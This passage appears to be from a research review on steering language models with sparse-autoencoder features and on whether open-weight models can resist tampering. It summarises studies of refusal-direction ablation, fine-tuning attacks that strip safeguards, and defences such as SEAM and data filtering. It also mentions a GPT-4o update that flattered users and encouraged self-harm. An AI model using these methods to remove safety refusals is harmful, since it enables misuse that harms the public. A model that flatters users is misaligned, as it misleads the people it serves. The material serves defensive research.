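Developers often choose a sparse-autoencoder feature by looking at the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that this can select features with little influence on the output. They projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it promotes most, then gave the feature two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of those 20 tokens after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

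In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. For example, a feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did not make the model mention the concept, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word were "primary". A feature at layer 22 rarely responded to the word "hair", but amplifying it could make the model write coherently about hair.

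A feature in an early layer that is active on flattering text may only help the model read such text. Removing the feature could make the model worse at reading without making it less sycophantic.

Filtering features by output score improved steering on AxBench, a benchmark that rates how well edits introduce a concept. In Gemma 2 9B, the score rose from 0.293 with unfiltered features to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 1.9-fold), and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2-fold). The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the benchmark's earlier results for sparse autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

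The output score suits concepts expressed in particular words. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, yet edits to refusal and persona often work best there. These behaviours depend on further processing, so a low output score doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant to them. A developer would need a score based on the behaviour itself, such as the change in how often the model abandons correct answers.

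Sparse features can also show what a difference-in-means direction contains. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 16 features on the differences between paired activations from medical and general text. In Qwen2.5 7B, the "medical" direction at layer 20 separated into four usable parts: cell signalling, treatments, research findings and diseases. Steering along one part introduced more consistent concepts across prompts than steering along the whole direction (average similarity 0.33 versus 0.21), though some of the improvement came from discarding unclear parts. A developer could similarly keep only the relevant part of a mixed direction, much as editing only a few attention heads limited the damage from persona edits.

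### Checks for a surgical edit

An edit deserves to be called surgical only if it changes the target behaviour and passes tests designed to find other changes. The evidence so far supports at least six:

1. Compare it with several random directions, applied at the same layers and the same relative size. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing persona directions during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. But the persona edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. A random control can show that a direction matters, but not that removing it is harmless.
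2. Test the behaviours closest to the target. For sycophancy, these include changing an answer in response to evidence. Safety belongs here even when the edit seems unrelated to it. Li and colleagues chose steering layers by how well they controlled each trait on harmless prompts, a test that could not have warned them about the loss of refusals.
3. Use several languages, including ones whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces. One of Upadhyaya and Sikdar's edits made Qwen much less likely to answer Vietnamese prompts in Vietnamese. Rare names and technical terms are a useful addition, because they depend most on the early layers.
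4. Have the model write long, open-ended replies and hold long conversations. A multiple-choice score can stay the same while the model's writing becomes repetitive.
5. Give the model decisions that have nothing to do with the behaviour, as Fafuła did with share-price predictions.
6. Run standard benchmarks, report each one separately and count the answers that changed in either direction.

The developer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. A result that is "not significant" may only mean that the test was too small to detect a loss. If an edit changes 5% of a model's answers, a test with 1,000 questions can measure the change in accuracy to within about 1.4 percentage points, and a test with 64 questions to within about 5.5. The developer should also compare competing edits at strengths that have the same effect on the target behaviour, since a weak edit will pass most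 of these checks by doing very little.

Activation capping is among the most broadly tested of these methods, with tests on benchmarks, jailbreaks and long conversations. Its main tests did not include other languages or unrelated decisions. Even an edit that passed all six checks could trigger a link like the one between Ducky's two traits, which appeared only when the researchers strengthened a particular behaviour.

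## What overlap means for tamper resistance

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can also switch off any filter that runs alongside the model, and that the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Any protection must therefore come from the weights themselves. Overlap between refusal and basic abilities makes precise edits harder for developers, but it might also make the model harder to tamper with.

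### The hopeful argument

If refusal depends on the same directions or weights as grammar and arithmetic, anyone who removes refusal also damages those abilities and ends up with a model that answers every request badly. They can still remove the safeguard, but they have little reason to.

The argument depends on the least damaging way of removing refusal. If Δ is a change to the model and D(Δ) is the loss of general ability it causes, the protection is:

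protection = minimum of D(Δ), over all changes Δ that remove refusal

One clumsy edit that ruins a model says little about this minimum, because an attacker can try something else. For the minimum to be high, three things must be true:

- The overlap is in the parts of the model that control refusal.
- It persists when someone trains the model further.
- Cheap retraining cannot restore the abilities that were lost.

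Overlap can deter tampering with refusal only in layers that control refusal. The early layers do not meet this condition, because ablating a single layer there barely changes refusal of harmful requests. An attacker does not need to edit those layers, so any damage from editing them would not deter an attack. Even Arditi and colleagues' ablation, which included the early layers, did little harm to performance on most benchmarks.

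Shared weights are a bigger obstacle to tampering, since safety training and ordinary training change many of the same weights. But Wei and colleagues removed most of Llama 2's refusals, with a real but limited loss in its other abilities, by leaving the weights essential to ordinary answers unchanged.

### How current models stand

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these safeguards. The team ran nine attacks on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which other researchers had already trained to resist tampering. Eight attacks fine-tune the weights, two of them on harmless data to imitate a well-meaning user. The ninth perturbs the model's internal representations while it runs. For each model, the team searched for the version of each attack that made replies most harmful without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder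 form of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a reply fulfils a harmful request.

For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar scores, so size offers no obvious protection. Even harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful, usually with little loss of ability.

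When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3 8B without the limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. So the hopeful argument is right that removing refusal can badly damage a model. But other versions of the attacks made the same model harmful and left most of its ability intact, and an attacker would choose one of those.

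The defended models did little better. The best of the five was trained with TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

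Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences themselves. Two of them, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama 3 8B models from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing among the test's ten options. Harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. Either the harmfulness score is too high for poor answers, or a model can fail an academic test and still write a convincing harmful reply. Either possibility is a problem for the hopeful argument, which assumes that general damage makes harmful answers worthless.

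Tuning the defences helped only against weak attacks. With better settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after a deliberately weakened attack. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two tuned defences brought any model's harmfulness below 0.82.

None of the benchmark's nine attacks ablates a refusal direction, so the benchmark tests whether safeguards survive training more than whether their directions overlap with other features. It also measured ability on only 560 questions from one test, which could miss damage to long replies or to the handling of rare words.

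### Spreading refusal over more directions

Refusal is easy to remove if one direction controls it. Spreading refusal over many directions should make removal harder, and two studies looked at whether training can do this.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the standard one, one trained with disturbed input embeddings, and one given latent adversarial training at the fourth layer. In each, they subtracted the activations for 100 harmless instructions from those for 100 harmful ones, and used singular value decomposition to see how many directions accounted for the differences. They then ablated each model's refusal direction and counted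 how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

| Training | Variation along first direction | Variation along second direction | Requests still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 5% | 20% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 44% | 5% | 38% |
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 17% |

Abbas and colleagues expected disturbed activations to spread refusal over many directions. Instead, the first two directions accounted for about three-quarters of the variation, and ablating a single direction worked at least as well as before. They describe this model as more vulnerable than the standard one, but the difference between 17% and 20% is small enough to be chance. Disturbing the embeddings nearly doubled the refusals that survived, although the model still answered most of the requests.

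The version with disturbed activations held up better when the researchers ablated directions taken from the other two models. This offers little protection in practice, because anyone with the weights can compute the model's own direction and ablate that instead. That direction was also the most effective one against all three models.

Abbas and colleagues ablated each layer's own refusal direction at that layer in three models. Ablation was most effective at layer 14 of 32 in all three, but in the model trained with disturbed activations, ablation at layers 2 to 4 produced an unusually high share of invalid replies. The training had disturbed layer 4, which might explain the result there, but the researchers have no explanation for layers 2 and 3. This is one of the few direct observations of an early refusal edit breaking a model's output. The experiment had no random direction for comparison,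 so it doesn't show that refusal overlapped with language processing. The early-layer failures also didn't protect the model, because ablation at layer 14 still worked.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the reason refusal is so concentrated and found part of it in the wording of the training examples. Most refusals begin the same way, with "I'm sorry" or "I can't". When a model trains on the first word r of a refusal, the gradient at its last layer is:

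g = Wp − w_r

Here p lists the probability the model gives each possible word, W is the output matrix, and w_r is the column of W for the word r. If every example starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term, −w_I, and training keeps pushing activations in much the same direction.

Labunets measures the spread with stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 when all the rows point the same way and grows as they spread out. For the list of first words in a training set, it works out as:

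stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common word)

This is about 1.1 if nine in ten refusals begin with "I", and 16 if there are 16 equally common openings. The spread in the model's activations is much smaller because the other term, Wp, and the earlier layers also shape the gradient.

The experiments used OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. Without changing the model, Labunets first compared sets of harmful prompts. The recorded refusals in each set had between 1 and 16 different first words. Sets with more varied first words had a higher stable rank in the middle and late layers, but about the same stable rank in the early layers. Ablating one direction also produced less harmful responses on the more varied sets than on the less varied ones. But the prompts differed between sets, so something other than the first words could explain the results.

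In a second experiment, Labunets kept the prompts fixed, training the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, and compared versions that had just reached a refusal rate of 60%. Those trained on more openings kept more of their refusals after ablation. This is better evidence that varied wording helps, and the method requires almost no extra work from a developer. However, the evidence comes from one small model refusing chemistry questions, and Labunets considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

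The study did not test removing several directions at once, which is the obvious response to spreading refusal across directions. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several can suppress refusal more than removing any one of them. This could do little harm to other abilities, since ablating 16 random directions in OLMo's 2,048 dimensions would remove only about 0.8% of an activation's squared length on average. Spreading refusal makes its directions harder to find, but removing them does much damage only if they also overlap with features the model needs. Neither study tested whether the gains survive fine-tuning, which does not require finding the directions.

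### Models trained to break

Developers train self-destructive models so that learning harmful behaviour damages the models' other abilities, rather than relying on whatever overlap already exists. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) call their version SEAM in *Self-Destructive Language Models*.

It works on gradients, which show how training changes the weights. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. An attacker's training step of size η changes the weights by −ηg_a, which changes the loss on ordinary text by approximately:

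change in ordinary loss ≈ −η (g_a·g_b)

The attacker's step also helps with ordinary text if the two gradients point in similar directions, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. For example, if the attacker's gradient is g_a = (1, 0) and the gradient for ordinary text is g_b = (−0.8, 0.6), their cosine is −0.8, and an attacker's step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary loss by 0.08.

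SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as negative as possible, using a loss with three parts:

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βcos(g_a, g_b)

The first part makes harmful answers less likely, so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the first part from ruining the model. The third sets the trap by minimising a cosine between gradients. This would normally require second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

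Before any attack, adding the trap lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four multiple-choice benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. The modified model also learned most ordinary tasks about as well as the original. The table shows the results of five attacks of increasing strength. In this test, Wang and colleagues built the trap using seven categories of harmful content and attacked the model with other categories.

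| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: benchmark average | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| 1 (weakest) | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 50.2% | 1.5% | 47.7% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| 4 | 79.6% | 48.8% | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| 5 (strongest) | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The undefended model became harmful and kept its abilities, but SEAM's model lost nearly all of its advantage over guessing under the strongest attack. When the researchers left out the cosine term, attacks no longer lowered the benchmark scores, so that term causes the collapse. This is the best evidence that training can create a link between safety and ability.

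The first attack, which was the weakest, was the most successful. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its benchmark average is above 30%. By that standard the attack only just succeeded, and the defended model was still less than half as harmful as the undefended one. When they mixed harmful examples into mostly harmless training data, the undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6%, while the defended model's stayed below 10% and its abilities survived, so the defence worked by resisting the attack without the model collapsing.

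Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, which seems to meet the condition that retraining can't easily repair the damage. But an attacker doesn't have to repair the model, because they can go back to the original download and try a gentler method. The trap therefore has to work against every attack someone might try. Wang and colleagues tested a few attacks adapted to their defence and leave others to future work, especially attacks that aim for a specific harmful task while preserving the model's abilities.

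### Why trained defences erode

The cosine in SEAM's loss describes the released weights. If an attacker's training moves them by Δθ, the ordinary gradient becomes approximately:

g_b(θ + Δθ) ≈ g_b(θ) + H_bΔθ

H_b is the matrix of second derivatives of the ordinary loss. As Δθ grows, the second term can change the gradient's direction until it no longer opposes the harmful gradient, and nothing in the released model prevents this.

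Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that other defences have the same kind of weakness. They reviewed 15 and sorted them by what each one protects against:

- Small changes: the model should stay safe if someone shifts its weights or activations by a limited amount.
- Recovery of information: training scrambles the activations for harmful text, so that an attacker has less to build on.
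- A simulated attack: the developer imitates a short attack during training and penalises the result.
- Harmful learning in general: training links it to a loss of ability, as in SEAM.

Each defence assumes some limit on the attack, such as how far the weights will move or how long the attack will last. The developer has to choose these limits before releasing the model, and the attacker can then exceed them by training for longer.

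To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three strengths with the same harmful data, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points along the way. All 72 defended models finished more harmful than they began, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, harmfulness rose over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences did little to delay it. In Llama 3.1 8B under the strongest attack, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

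The increases varied widely around the average, and the smallest was only 0.022. The table shows four cases under the strongest attack, with ability measured as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
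| VAA, Qwen3 8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

The Vaccine result counts most against the hopeful argument, because the model became both more harmful and more capable. The attack used only harmful examples, but training on them seems to have repaired some of the model's general ability. CTRAP, a self-destructive defence, trains the model to break down after a simulated attack. Its model lost about 7 points of ability, which is probably too little to deter an attacker.

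VAA, which trains the model to stay safe when its weights shift, did better. After the attack, the Qwen3 model performed close to chance, which is what a defender would want. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low throughout, but before any attack the defended model scored 0.425 on the ability measure, compared with 0.664 for the original. All users would therefore have a less capable model, even if no one ever attacked it.

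These results come from one run per setting and one set of harmful data. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM, so their results do not contradict the finding that it collapses under strong attacks, although their argument about limited assumptions also applies to it. A model ending up more harmful than at release is also a low bar for calling a defence eroded, because a defence could make an attack much harder and still count as eroded.

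Other outside tests have had similar results. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues write that enough data and training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it burdensome.

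### Removing knowledge instead of guarding it

A developer can also avoid the problem by never training the model on the dangerous material. Tampering can get a model to explain material that it learned in training but refuses to explain. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to train the model on it first.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology that could be misused, with a public set of questions designed as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list. One version removed them all, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones.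 Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The filtered models performed much worse than unfiltered ones on the target topics, with no apparent loss of ability elsewhere. This gap lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times as much as defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to disrupt its own activations on harmful material.

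Filtering did not stop the models from answering well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because they could still read biology they had not memorised. Circuit breaking helped here, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues also note that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They think collecting good data would be harder for an attacker, since the harmless research dataset they used had cost its makers over $200,000.

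Filtering training data also does not replace refusal. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which a model can show without special knowledge. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how to filter out abilities with both good and bad uses, such as finding security flaws. This is another form of overlap, because the same documents may contain both the dangerous and the useful knowledge.

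In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues questioned whether the filtered models were resistant at all in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They start from the fact that different sets of weights can compute the same function. Such models give identical answers, but training can change one much faster than another. Slow learning under attack might therefore be due to a model's particular set of weights rather than missing information.

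They rewrote the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' models without changing any of the models' answers, then trained each version briefly on the biology questions. The table shows accuracy after this training, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
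| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions. Rewriting the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the data. Rosati and colleagues say the original resistance results are artefacts of how the models were written.

That conclusion is stronger than their data support. On new questions, which are the better test because a model can memorise the training ones, the rewritten filtered model was still 6 points behind the unfiltered one. With only three runs, that gap could be noise or a real difference. The runs were also only a small fraction as long as O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks, and elsewhere in the paper Rosati and colleagues limit the conclusion to these runs. The runs do show that comparing learning speeds alone can't establish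 resistance, and that a model can look resistant when nothing has been removed from it.

Their theoretical argument is more general. Suppose a model has a single weight a and outputs ax, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x. With a = 0, it outputs 0 for everything, so its outputs contain no information about the right answers, but its input already contains the feature it needs. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 gives a = 1, and the model then gets every answer right.

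A real filtered model also retains plenty of ordinary biology that could help it learn the missing part. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a model's lack of information at release can't guarantee that it will be slow to learn it later, though filtering may still be useful. Anyone who wants that guarantee also has to show something about how the model changes under training.

### The cost to defenders

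A safeguard tied to basic language processing would be hard for its own developer to correct. Suppose a model refuses too many medical questions. If every edit that weakens refusal also damages the model's grammar, the developer's fix will damage it too. Spreading refusal over many directions has a similar drawback, since a developer who wants to adjust it has to find those directions, just as an attacker would. These drawbacks are inferred, since no study has directly tested how hard entangled safeguards are to correct.

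The closest evidence suggests that legitimate fine-tuning can still work when training creates the link deliberately. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 requests that sound sensitive but are harmless. One model was protected by SEAM, which penalises learning from harmful examples. It wrongly refused 16% of safe prompts before this training and 8% afterwards. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts, compared with 90% for the undefended model after the same training, and its benchmark average rose slightly. The training did not trigger SEAM because the examples were harmless. Any damage caused by natural overlap between refusal and language would not depend on whether the examples were harmful. Legitimate work that needs harmful text, such as generating examples to train a content filter, could still trigger SEAM because it resembles an attack.

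Mistakes in an open model also last longer. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, whose existing copies nobody can withdraw. Users of such a model need to be able to fix its faults themselves, and a safeguard that makes the model worse when its weights are changed could prevent this. Meanwhile, an attacker who finds one model too well protected can download another, and nearly all the models in TamperBench would suit the purpose.
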